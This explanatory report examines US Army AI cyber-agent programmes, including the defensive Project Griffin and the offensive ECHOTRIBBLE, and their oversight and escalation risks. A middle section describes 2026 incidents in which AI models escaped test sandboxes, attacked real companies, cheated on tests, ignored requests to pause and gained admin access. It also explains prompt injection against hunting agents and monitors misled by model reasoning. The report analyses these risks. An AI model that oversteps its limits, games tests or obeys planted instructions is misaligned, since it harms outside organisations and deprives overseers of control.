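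A master switch would presumably stop good responses along with bad ones, leaving analysts to handle the attack by hand. Wayne Sok, the Army's product manager for defensive cyber systems, said that the Army now analyses and responds to threats "at the human speed", which he wants IRON to fix. Commanders might therefore hesitate to press the switch. Separate switches for each location or function would make the decision easier.

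### What can't anyone undo?

Reversing a command doesn't always reverse its effects. Public descriptions of the solicitation don't specify which actions are irreversible, so the table below is inferred from how such tools generally work. The last two actions in the table may not be among IRON's seven functions.

| Action | What undoing it restores | What it can't restore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary firewall block | The connection | Orders and messages that failed in the meantime |
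| Isolating a machine | Access to the network | Lost working time; surprise, if the intruder noticed |
| Patching | Sometimes the old version, along with its flaw | Evidence in memory, if the machine had to restart |
| Stopping a program | The program, if it restarts properly | Unsaved work and the contents of its memory |
| Deleting a file | The file, if there is a copy | Everything in it, if there isn't |

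An agent should probably have more freedom to block traffic for ten minutes than to patch a server, even though people usually think of patching as maintenance. A patch fixes a weakness permanently, while a temporary block mainly gives defenders time to respond. But a patch can also break an old application that a unit depends on, and removing it may take longer than installing it did. If an intruder is already inside, the patch doesn't remove them, and restarting the server can destroy evidence that a Cyber Protection Team would need.

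The undo function could also fail if IRON isolates certain machines. If it isolates a domain controller, administrators may be unable to log in to the system that would reverse the isolation. The undo could also fail if IRON cuts off the server that sends commands to the security tools. The simplest precaution is to require human approval before IRON acts on those machines, whatever its confidence. Another is to let isolations expire, as temporary firewall blocks do, unless a person confirms them.

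Somebody also has to decide whether to undo an action, because restoring the connection lets the intruder back in if IRON was right. People would have time to review ten mistakes a day properly, but not 10,000. Reversing every isolation at once would also release the machines that IRON correctly isolated.

### The cost of being careful

The token costs that worry Sok depend heavily on the first threshold, which determines the alerts the model investigates. If each investigation cost $30, investigating every alert above the example's loose threshold would cost about $111 million a year, compared with about $2.1 million for the middle threshold and about $1 million for the strict one.

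Sina's *情报洞察｜美国陆军启动“狮鹫项目”以构建AI智能体网络自主防御体系* (2026) reproduces a comment from a Chinese information security journal, which argues that making detection more accurate often raises costs sharply. This is true if the accuracy comes from a large model reading more logs. But a better conventional filter, which uses no tokens, can improve accuracy and cut costs by passing on fewer false alarms. The companies that do best on cost may therefore be those that use the AI model least.

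Sok also wants IRON itself to be secure, because vulnerable agents would give an enemy something new to attack.

### From 100 proposals to two contracts

The Army bought Griffin quickly. Pugh said on 19 August that a call for solutions would come out in the next day or two, and companies' first proposals were due on 27 August. He did not want the process to stay "open for months". The acquisition office behind Griffin had already explained why it wanted to buy quickly when discussing an electronic warfare project. DVIDS's *CPE-IEW&S Kicks Off First CSO Solicitation Focused on Electromagnetic Warfare* quotes an official as saying that buying faster means "solutions won't be outdated by the time we deliver them".

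The Army received more than 100 proposals, narrowed them down to ten companies, and then chose two, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology. It announced the selection about two months after the deadline. The solicitation allowed the Army to limit the second phase, in which companies pitched their ideas, to seven companies. Either the Army did not use that limit, or the ten were a shortlist from before the pitches.

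World Wide Technology is working with Crogl to connect AI agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use. A World Wide Technology vice president wrote on LinkedIn that the connections would use APIs, which let programs send requests to each other, and MCP, a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools. The executive called the work a "prototype" and compared it to projects for the Air Force, Harper reports. This sounds like the fourth step of IRON's process, which sends commands to the security tools, although it could also cover the sensor feeds. Amazon Web Services' share of the work and the division of the $2.6 million are not public. Sok said in August that Griffin would combine several products.

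That sum is small for the Army. GovConWire's *DISA Seeks Sources for $850M Army Endpoint Security Management Requirement* describes plans for a single contract worth up to $850 million, more than 300 times as much, to manage security on the Army's computers. The notice was only market research, so the contract may never happen, but the comparison suggests Griffin is at an early stage. The $2.6 million might pay for a serious trial on part of the network, but hardly for defending the whole Army.

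### The other parts of the programme

Griffin belongs to a larger programme that grew out of the April tabletop exercise. DefenseScoop calls it ARDS, for Army Rapid Development of Cyber Defense Systems, while AFCEA spells it ARDIS. Pugh's office considered about 20 possible capabilities and chose three. The others are:

- Panoptic Junction, the monitoring tool that ARCYBER already had. Pugh wants it to "take action" on the threats it finds, and to add agents that deceive intruders. Al Mollenkopf, the science adviser to ARCYBER's commander, is in charge of this work.
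- The purple teams of agents. A purple team combines attackers and defenders, so that each learns from the other.

Deception could make automatic response much safer. If the Army puts a fake shipment database on the network, no clerk has a reason to open it, so someone who does is much more likely to be an intruder than someone who behaves oddly. Administrators and scanning software may still access it by accident, but IRON could probably act on these alerts with far fewer mistakes than on alerts about odd behavior. Pugh's October statement about the Griffin awards also mentions tools to "detect, divert and deceive", so the two projects may have started to overlap.

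If IRON and Panoptic Junction can both send commands to the same tools, one might isolate a machine to stop an intruder while the other keeps it connected to watch the intruder. Task Force Lexington's agents might be searching that machine too. The Army hasn't said which system would take priority or whether one kill switch would stop them all.

Neither the Army nor the two companies seem to have published any results from Griffin since the awards in late October. The most useful figures in a first report would be the number of automatic actions per day, the share that people had to undo, and the number of planted attacks that IRON missed.

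## Are agents also being built to attack?

Yes, though the Army's plan to use agents against adversaries was only at the prototype stage in autumn 2026. Under a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, ARCYBER wants agents that move through networks by themselves and "neutralise" targets there. It chose a company's bid on 8 October, four days before Eubank spoke about the all-agent Cyber Protection Team. Antipov (2026) points out in *Пентагон хочет использовать агентов с искусственным интеллектом против врагов* that there is no public evidence that the Army has used such agents in a real offensive operation.

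### What officials have said about attack

Eubank has said openly that AI helps ARCYBER attack networks as well as defend them, but Ceder doesn't report what the AI does in an attack. An agent could support an attack by sorting intelligence about an enemy's network without ever touching it, or it could do something much more serious, such as picking out a machine and disabling it. Eubank's remarks fit either possibility, so they don't show that agents had already attacked anyone.

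One of the first jobs Task Force Lexington gave its agents, exploitation analyst, is a better clue. In the Pentagon's list of cyber jobs, this analyst looks for ways into target networks, which is mainly offensive and intelligence work. Eubank hasn't said how much of that job the agents do, or on whose networks.

The command's red team of agents attacks the Army's own network as a test, which is different from attacking an adversary. The Army has agreed to the test, and can stop it and repair any damage. In an operation against an adversary, the network's owner hasn't agreed and will try to stop the agent, and a mistake may harm somebody outside the conflict. According to Biddle, human soldiers, such as those of the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade, have largely carried out these operations until now.

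The Army's stated aims were narrower in August 2025, when FedTech reported that Barrett's long-term goals included autonomous cyber defence and using AI for electronic warfare. Electronic warfare can include attacks, such as jamming an enemy's radios, but the article doesn't mention autonomous attacks on computer networks.

### What the public records describe

ARCYBER's technology centre, ArCTIC, runs ECHOTRIBBLE with the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC) in Augusta, Georgia. Georgia Cyber Innovation & Training Center's *Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC)* describes CFIC as an innovation hub that helps ARCYBER with defending the DODIN and "delivering cyberspace effects", a military phrase that can include disrupting an enemy's computers. CFIC works under an Other Transaction Authority agreement, which frees the military from many of its usual contracting rules.

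CFIC has published a good deal about the competition. Stanciuc found these dates and numbers on its website:

- 24 June 2026: CFIC and ArCTIC held an event in Augusta for 43 people from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Dakota State University and an Air Force cyber squadron.
- Summer and early autumn: companies submitted 65 white papers, or short written proposals.
- 6 to 8 October: five companies presented their ideas online to an assessment team.
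- 8 October: the team chose one bid, with a statement of work and a contract to follow.
- 13 October: CFIC told all the companies where they stood.
- About 23 November: the planned date for delivery of a prototype.

The published requirements could almost describe a defensive tool. They call for software that explores a network, notices anomalies and is capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets", as a Cyber Protection Team does. The software has to work on "contested, air-gapped, or cloud-native systems", and the Army has its own air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks, to protect. The stealth requirement, which Antipov mentions, points more towards offence, although a defender may also want to hide from an intruder.

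### What The Intercept's documents add

Biddle quotes a question-and-answer document, obtained by The Intercept, in which ARCYBER told vendors that ECHOTRIBBLE is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, which leaves room for some defensive ones.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command ECHOTRIBBLE AI Agents* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's report, the Army would set "predefined triggers" that determine what the agent attacks and where. After that, the agent should be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior", contact the Army as little as possible, and remove itself when it has finished.

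| Question | CFIC's public records | Documents obtained by The Intercept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is it for? | Finding and neutralising "threats/targets" | Mainly offensive missions |
| What can "neutralise" mean? | No definition reported | Disabling a target for a time or for good, or deleting it |
| How will people supervise it? | "Minimal human oversight" | The same, with triggers set in advance and little reporting back |
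| Who will build it? | One company, unnamed | No company reported |

Neither Stanciuc nor Bot Mutiny has seen the documents, so the evidence for the offensive focus comes from one news organisation. But the documents are probably genuine, because some of their wording also appears on CFIC's website. CFIC has also published the slides from the June event. They include a hypothetical example, also reported by The Intercept, in which the software starts on one laptop and spreads to other devices on the same network.

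Antipov notes that, under the public requirements, the agent only has to work inside an isolated, or "air-gapped", system once somebody has delivered it there. It doesn't have to cross the gap by itself. A person would therefore still have to decide to send the agent in, even if nobody could reach it afterwards.

### Has the Army received the prototype?

There seems to have been no public report of a delivery by early December 2026, and nobody appears to have named the company. Amazon Web Services went to the June event and later won part of Project Griffin, but that doesn't show that it bid on ECHOTRIBBLE.

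The November date was probably unrealistic by the time ARCYBER chose a bid. According to Stanciuc, delivery was planned in the slides for about six months after work started. Six months before 23 November is late May, a month before the event for vendors, so the six months may have included some of the Army's own preparation. The winning company was selected only 46 days before the planned delivery and didn't yet have a contract. If it needs six months to build the prototype, the earliest delivery date is about April 2027, though a company that already had most of the software could be quicker.

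Even a working prototype might never be used. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, complained in June that industry's prototypes had "withered in the so-called valley of death" between demonstration and operational use, according to Alliance for Fort Gordon's *Cyber Innovation Warfare center will pair industry side-by-side with operators* (2026). She was introducing a new US Cyber Command centre meant to close that gap, so more prototypes may reach operational use in future.

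### "Minimal human oversight" and "human-in-the-loop"

Eubank's statement on 12 October that all work was human-in-the-loop probably doesn't contradict CFIC's requirement that the software "must operate with minimal human oversight", because Eubank said "right now" and ARCYBER had only just chosen who would build ECHOTRIBBLE.

He was also describing a different set of agents, which Task Force Lexington builds inside the command, whereas ECHOTRIBBLE is a competition for outside companies. No public account links the two, although ARCYBER is responsible for both and could apply lessons from one to the other.

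The two programmes take conflicting approaches to trust. ARCYBER says it watches its agents work and loosens their guardrails gradually, but with ECHOTRIBBLE it asked for minimal oversight before it had an agent to watch. The task force's agents check in every day, whereas an ECHOTRIBBLE agent would contact its operators as rarely as possible. The command would therefore have to gather nearly all its evidence about the agent's judgement on test networks, where agents often do better than on live ones.

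ARCYBER could still call an ECHOTRIBBLE mission human-in-the-loop if a person approved the target and the triggers before launch, but that would stretch the term a long way. Approving a missile strike on a building covers nearly everything the missile will do, whereas an agent sent into an unfamiliar network chooses its own route and decides which machine matches the description of the target. By the usual definition, a person would have to approve those choices too. If nobody can see the agent or stop it, the mission isn't human-on-the-loop either.

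The requirement may describe what the software must be able to do rather than how the Army will always use it. On a network with a safe connection, the agent might find the target and wait for permission to disable it. The public descriptions don't mention such a mode. The Army would be wise to ask for one, because it would let operators compare the agent's choices with their own before sending it somewhere they couldn't reach it.

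Supervision after the mission may also be difficult. If the agent deletes itself and leaves no record, the Army may learn that the target has stopped working but not what else the agent did. Task Force Lexington's training cycle depends on people finding and correcting mistakes. ECHOTRIBBLE's operators couldn't do that unless the agent sent back a log or somebody recovered one, and either would make the operation easier for the enemy to discover.

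### The case for letting the agent decide

The published requirements don't explain why the Army wants so little oversight, but it is probably for two military reasons. An agent on an isolated network can't ask for permission, so any software the Army uses to reach a target there must either make its own decisions or follow fixed instructions. If the agent does have a connection, every message it sends or receives gives the enemy a chance to notice it.

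An autonomous agent could be safer than a program with fixed instructions because it could attack more precisely, as long as it understands what it is looking at. Suppose planners believe a server controls an enemy's air defences, but by the time the software arrives the server has been moved to a hospital. A fixed program would disable it anyway if it still matched the description, while a good agent might notice the patient records and stop.

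Losing contact also lowers how certain an agent needs to be before it acts. The rule used for IRON, which weighs the harm of a mistake against the harm of waiting, works here too. Suppose a mistake would do 300 units of harm. If the agent can ask an officer and the delay does only 5 units of harm, it should act alone only when it is more than 98 per cent certain. If it can't ask anyone, waiting means giving up the whole mission. For a mission worth 100 units, the threshold falls to 75 per cent.

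This calculation makes the military case, but it also shows the danger, because the agent may act on weaker evidence exactly when nobody can check it. If the possible mistake is shutting down a hospital, at 9,900 units of harm, the threshold goes back up to 99 per cent. Somebody would have to build those differences in harm into the agent before launch, including for kinds of machine that the planners hadn't expected to find.

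Military researchers were discussing autonomous agents well before today's language models. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes a 2017 NATO workshop on agents for defence. A defensive agent that loses contact is at least still on a network its own side knows.

The military also trusts people, and some machines, to work with little contact. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security website, cites Sea Hunter, an unmanned vessel that tracks submarines under sparse remote supervision. It argues that commanders should treat agents as subordinates rather than tools because, unlike tools, subordinates can break rules. This seems right as a warning. But a commander who sends a soldier out of radio contact relies on the soldier's judgement, and the main dispute is whether an agent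 has enough judgement to be trusted in the same way.

### What the critics fear

The Intercept quoted three critics. One of them, David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, called it "incredibly dangerous" to build autonomous AI systems with a mandate to neutralise threats. He said AI systems had knowingly attacked systems that weren't their intended targets. The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 show that his worry has a real basis. Krueger also founded Evitable, which campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so he would presumably object to ECHOTRIBBLE even with good safeguards.

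Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant and used to work on cybersecurity for Microsoft and the US government, made a more specific objection. "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" he asked. He gave the example of an adversary who controls an attack through computers at an American water utility. An agent following the adversary might go through the utility and take it down too. Many small businesses and public bodies have no cybersecurity specialist, so they would struggle to notice the damage or recover from it.

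The chance of a mistake grows along a long path, as it does on a long defensive mission. If an agent decides whether it may touch each of 50 machines and is right 99 per cent of the time, it has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong, assuming the errors are independent. Most of these mistakes might be harmless, but an agent can hit its target and still do serious damage elsewhere, so the Army can't judge the software only by how often it hits its targets.

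William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation who studies military AI, doubts that agents have the judgement they would need. He told The Intercept that publicly available AI lacks the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. He also said that such a system may pursue its goal in ways its operators didn't intend if the software around it isn't well built. His objection is the best reply to the argument that an agent would spare the hospital, because an agent could read the patient records and still not recognise them as a reason to stop the attack. The objection could weaken as models improve, and the Army could test it by putting protected systems in the agent's way on a practice network. Anderson's objection would remain, because even an agent with good judgement can't always tell who depends on a machine.

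An enemy may have agents too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns of autonomous systems that interact and compete at machine speed, often with limited human oversight. If a defensive agent blocks ECHOTRIBBLE's route, ECHOTRIBBLE may take another that its planners never considered. Operators on both sides might not know about the exchange until it was over.

ARCYBER did not answer The Intercept's questions, including one about how the Army would prevent accidental damage, according to Bot Mutiny. It doesn't seem to have replied to the critics since. The closest thing to an official comment came in August, when an Army official acknowledged that an OpenAI model had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to DefenseScoop's article on Project Griffin. But Griffin is defensive, and its administrators are supposed to get a kill switch and an undo function.

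A kill switch doesn't work on an agent that nobody can reach, so the Army would need built-in limits that the agent can't change, such as a list of networks it may enter, a cap on the number of copies and a time after which it stops even if it hasn't found the target. The Army could also tell the agent to do nothing when it is unsure what a machine is for. These limits would make some missions fail, and ARCYBER hasn't said whether it asked the bidders for any of them.

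## What can go wrong?

An agent on the Army's network could go beyond its task, follow instructions that an enemy has planted, or damage the network it is defending. It could also be drawn into a contest with an automated attacker that moves too fast for people to control. There is strong evidence that agents exceed their tasks and that attackers can mislead them, but the concern about runaway escalation still rests mostly on argument.

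### Agents that go beyond their task

In 2026, four AI companies disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Company | How its models reached the internet | What they entered | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Through flaws in an internal service | Hugging Face's servers and some of OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face reported an attack; OpenAI linked it to its models four days later |
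| Anthropic | Set-up error in an outside company's tests | Several organisations' systems | Anthropic searched its old test records |
| Meta | Set-up error | One company's systems | Meta announced it in August |
| Google | Apparent set-up error in an outside company's test | Three companies' systems | The Wall Street Journal reported it in September, four months after the test |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most complicated case. AI agents were taking a test that required them to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. They had no direct internet access, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents that got stuck used this service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. They then looked for answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into dozens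 of its servers using leaked login details and previously unknown flaws.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the test also checked their method, which OpenAI's version didn't.

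OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw some of the messages in late May. In early July the agents overloaded the package service and caused an outage, and security staff rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been using it for. The service was running again by 8 July, and agents were back on the internet the same day. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), it had also gone to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents.

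Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and eventually found four incidents. In each, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the company's systems were reachable and its name matched the fictional target's. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software site, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the test from earlier points. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task.

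In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, Anthropic had concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. When the researchers re-ran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

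Less is known about the other two companies' cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's case to a configuration error, and Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account. According to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026), Google's Gemini reportedly took no information from the companies it entered. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in August, which had a different cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that it then took actions nobody had authorised.

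### Could ARCYBER's agents do the same?

These tests are a poor guide to how often an ARCYBER agent would stray. The companies had told their models to break into something, and had removed some safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. The incidents also aren't independent, because one testing company, Irregular, ran the tests in Anthropic's first three cases and Google's. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2026) links Irregular to the OpenAI and Meta incidents too.

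Some of the causes could still apply to the Army's agents. An agent hunting for an intruder who isn't there is much like an agent given an unsolvable test. If its training rewarded it for finding things, it may keep searching in places it shouldn't. The task force should therefore treat a well-documented "nothing found" as a success.

The Opus 4.7 case is also relevant because an Army agent might assume it is allowed to search any machine it can reach, and military networks connect to systems that belong to contractors and other services. None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems were in scope. An ARCYBER agent's orders should specify this, and the network should block its access to all other systems in case it ignores those orders.

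An agent moved from a sandbox to the live network may still have notes that describe its surroundings as a practice range. It may then treat a real shipment database as a copy it can safely break.

The Army's stated safeguards are narrow permissions, a sandbox and people who check the work. OpenAI also had a sandbox, but its agents got out through a service they needed for their work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that another model found signing-key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to give itself administrator access. So the task force would need to clean up thoroughly after any agent that exceeded its limits, or a later agent could use what it left behind.

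It is also hard to check whether an agent has strayed. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations in its first cases, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed the fourth case because it left out some runs that should have been included. The reliability of Eubank's statement that no Army agent has strayed depends on the quality of the search behind it.

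That first search found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. Under the rule used earlier, *n* runs without an incident give an upper limit of 3/*n* on the incident rate, so ARCYBER would need about 70,500 such runs to show that its agents caused harm less often than that. It would also have to judge the agents by their actions, because their written reasoning can mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

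### Agents that take orders from an intruder

A hunting agent has to read text that an intruder may have written, including emails, scripts, file names and log entries. Any of these could contain instructions meant for the agent, such as a note that a suspicious program is an approved update and should stay out of the report. A human analyst would find such a note very suspicious, but a language model may follow it. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection.

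Prompt injection (planting commands in text a model will read) works because the model receives its instructions and the material it is analysing as a single stream of text. Ordinary computers have hardware that keeps programs separate from data. In their paper for the Army Cyber Institute, Dotterrer and colleagues argue that language models have nothing equivalent, and so no principled way to tell commands from text they should only read. Developers can train a model to ignore planted commands, but this only makes the attack less likely to succeed.

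In a 2025 paper, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind defeated 12 recently published defences, with success rates above 90 per cent, by systematically tuning their attacks. Anthropic reported that same year that attacks succeeded about 1 per cent of the time in its own tests. The two results come from different attacks and systems, so they don't show that the problem shrank. A foreign intelligence service would probably have time to tune its attacks too.

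Even a 1 per cent success rate may be too high for an agent that reads millions of records. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the intruder would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in 300. The intruder would have to vary the wording, because repeating the same sentence wouldn't have this effect. But hundreds of strange messages in the logs might alert somebody.

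Defences have improved. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that the expert effort needed to get leading models to answer dangerous questions about biology rose 40-fold in six months. But those tests covered a different attack, in which the user tries to trick the model directly, and the institute still got past the safeguards of every model it tested. The 2026 paper concludes that no deployed system has proved fully robust.

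If ARCYBER uses open-weight models, an enemy can download the same ones and test planted messages on them in private until one works. The same message might not work on the command's agents, because the enemy wouldn't have their harness or instructions, but it would be a good start. The command would also have to build for itself some of the protections that commercial companies put around their models.

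### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Since nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, the sensible approach is to limit the damage. Dotterrer and colleagues recommend a rule from Meta, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which no agent should have all of these at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to material that an outsider may have written
- the ability to take actions with serious consequences.

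A hunting agent can't avoid the first two, because it reads the Army's logs and an intruder can write in them. So under the rule, it shouldn't be able to change the network by itself. ARCYBER's policy of leaving risky decisions to people is consistent with the rule. Project Griffin's system for responding to attacks would break the rule if the Army let it act without approval on alerts that an intruder can influence.

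Dividing the work among several agents doesn't automatically help. A host agent might read a planted instruction and repeat it in its summary, and a coordinator with more authority might then act on it. The OpenAI incident shows that agents can trust each other too much. One agent paused because it doubted it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part.

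The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, writes that if agents read each other's emails and shared documents, they have the ingredients for a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In this case the worm would be a piece of text. This is a warning about what could happen, but each step resembles something OpenAI's agents did.

The connections between agents and their tools are another weak point. World Wide Technology plans to use the MCP standard for these connections in its part of Griffin. According to Dotterrer and colleagues, an attacker who takes over an MCP server can manipulate what an agent reads and which tools it uses. Ordinary precautions help, such as giving each server as few permissions as possible and locking the version of each tool so nobody can swap it unnoticed.

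In August, the Army's Wayne Sok warned companies interested in Griffin that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed", DefenseScoop reported. He noted that the Hugging Face attack had been unintended and asked his audience to think about what adversaries could do on purpose.

Griffin's requirements include an audit trail and a zero-trust design, but neither solves this problem. Zero trust can check whether an agent is allowed to give a command, but a misled agent may give one that is allowed. An audit trail helps people find a wrong action later, but it is less useful if the agent was misled into leaving something out, because the reviewer sees a normal report about a clean depot. To measure this risk, the task force could plant such messages in its practice logs and count how often its agents obey them.

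### Defences that break the network

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, one of the companies that later joined the Army's tabletop exercise, sent its customers a faulty update. It caused the largest accident involving automated security software, though it had nothing to do with AI agents. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start up to receive a fix, so staff had to repair them by hand.

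The case shows how far one mistake can spread. Security software runs with deep access on every machine and receives commands from a central point, so the mistake broke an average of about 109,000 computers a minute. A system that can isolate or patch machines across the Army's network would have similar reach. The case can't show how often an agent would make such a mistake, because the software wasn't responding to an attack and no model made a decision.

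A smaller accident in April 2010 was more like a wrong decision by an agent. An update caused McAfee's antivirus software to mistake an essential Windows file for a virus and quarantine it, as it was designed to do with viruses. Affected computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly.

Agents can also cause an outage without taking any defensive action. OpenAI's package service failed in July because the agents used it too heavily. A hunting agent that can only read logs could overload a log server in the same way. If the server can handle 100 searches a minute and 50 copies of an agent each send ten a minute, it receives five times its limit. Analysts would then lose access to the logs during a hunt.

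Griffin's confidence thresholds, kill switch and undo function cover the commands that agents send to security tools, but the published descriptions don't mention a limit on searches. An undo command also can't reach a computer that won't start, a problem CrowdStrike's customers faced.

A gradual rollout would have limited the damage in 2024, and would also suit an agent's actions. The agent could patch ten machines, wait five minutes to check that they still worked, then patch 100, and so on, with ten times as many at each stage. It would reach the 100,000-machine stage after 20 minutes. That is fast enough for a patch, but may be too slow for isolating machines during an attack that spreads in minutes. The Army would have to decide in advance which actions the agent should roll out gradually.

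Dotterrer and colleagues warn that a wrong defensive action can also open a gap for an attacker. An intruder who can't reach the shipment database might still take it offline by planting evidence that makes a defensive agent isolate it.

### Escalation between machines

"Escalation" can mean that two automated systems react to each other faster than people can follow, or that a state retaliates more strongly than it would have with time to think. Dotterrer and colleagues use the word mainly for the spread of attack skills to people who lacked them.

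Suppose an attacking agent takes a new route each time a defensive agent blocks one, and the defensive agent responds by isolating twice as many machines as before. If it isolates one machine in the first round, it isolates 1,024 in the eleventh. At one round a minute, that takes ten minutes, enough time for an officer who needs five minutes per decision to make two. By then, the defensive agent has caused most of the disruption the attacker wanted.

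Such a contest could become an international crisis only if somebody acted outside their own network. A defensive agent that only blocks and isolates can't attack another country, however fast it works. The danger grows if a state connects its defensive agents to offensive ones, or sends out agents it can't recall, as ECHOTRIBBLE might allow.

There is plenty of evidence that attacks are becoming automated. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a group of agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems without an operator. But this was one side attacking quickly, probably for money, so it doesn't show two automated sides escalating in response to each other.

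The OpenAI incident is a little closer. Security staff blocked a method of gaining extra privileges on the package service and rebuilt the service, but the agents found a new way through it to the internet the same day. That is roughly one round of action and reaction, although the defenders were human and didn't yet understand what the agents had been doing. The agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, even though they were more or less on the same side.

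The incident is better evidence for the risk of blaming the wrong party. For several days, Hugging Face knew that it was under attack but not by whom. A company in that position calls the police, but a military command in a crisis might blame its enemy when the real cause was another country's badly contained test. Faster defences wouldn't reduce this risk, because finding out who is responsible takes time.

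The Army's main stated safeguard is that people decide which risks to take. That should work well against hasty retaliation, as long as those people resist the pressure to respond at machine speed. It works less well against a fast exchange inside the network, where each block may look too minor to need approval. Griffin needs a cap on automatic actions for other reasons, and that cap would also force a pause in such an exchange.

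### Do the problems make each other worse?

Dotterrer and colleagues argue that these weaknesses form a loop, which they call the "control deficit". Technical flaws make operators distrust agents, and this distrust delays the agents' use, so the military doesn't gain the experience it needs to write good rules. Without good rules, advances in AI reach adversaries as easily as defenders. Adversaries then adopt agents, which pressures defenders to use theirs before anyone has fixed the flaws. They conclude that solving one problem at a time won't be enough.

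The argument comes from structured discussion among experts. The research team, based at West Point, met weekly for three months, reviewed the literature, and drew on their own experience and that of some anonymous specialists. They then chose the most important challenges and built a research agenda around them. They ran no experiment and describe their analysis as interpretive. Their views aren't official Army policy.

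This is a reasonable way to find problems that span specialisms, and several of the links are plausible. But it can't show how strong the links are, and the conclusion depends on their strength. If each of the four links passes on 70 per cent of a change, only 24 per cent comes back after a full circuit, and the loop makes the original problem about 1.3 times as large. If each passes on 95 per cent, the problem becomes about 5.4 times as large. The paper has no measurements that would distinguish between these cases.

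A loop can also work in the defenders' favour. If better protection against prompt injection made agents more trustworthy, the Army would gain useful experience sooner and could write better rules. By the paper's own logic, one good fix should help everywhere, so the claim that isolated fixes will fail must rest on something else. It may rest partly on how the team chose its challenges, because one criterion was that incremental improvements or isolated technical advances couldn't solve them.

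ARCYBER's experience doesn't fit the first half of the loop, in which distrust causes delay, very well. The command set up its task force in April 2026 and had mission elements on the live network by August, so distrust can't have delayed it much. The second half fits better, since officials constantly cite adversaries' use of AI as a reason to hurry. But a theory that predicts both delay and haste is hard to test without criteria for when to expect each.

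The paper also predates the July disclosures, and some of it already looks out of date. It describes attacking agents as lacking the persistence for long operations with many stages, but OpenAI's agents kept going for days despite repeated obstacles, and their persistence was a large part of the problem.

The paper suggests that AI companies supply the military with versions of their models without the civilian guardrails, because those guardrails can block legitimate work. Some commercial models do refuse defensive tasks, but the recommendation now also looks riskier. The models in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were running without some of their normal safeguards, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its first three cases. If the Army asks for models without guardrails, it will need to build replacements that keep an agent from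 leaving its task but still let it do its job.

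## Which rules apply to AI agents in military cyber operations?

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a rule specifically for AI agents in cyber operations, and its main policy on autonomous weapons excludes cyberspace. The agents are subject to older rules about who may order an operation, which software may run on a military network and whom an attack may harm. Most of those rules assume that a person makes the decisions.

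### Directive 3000.09

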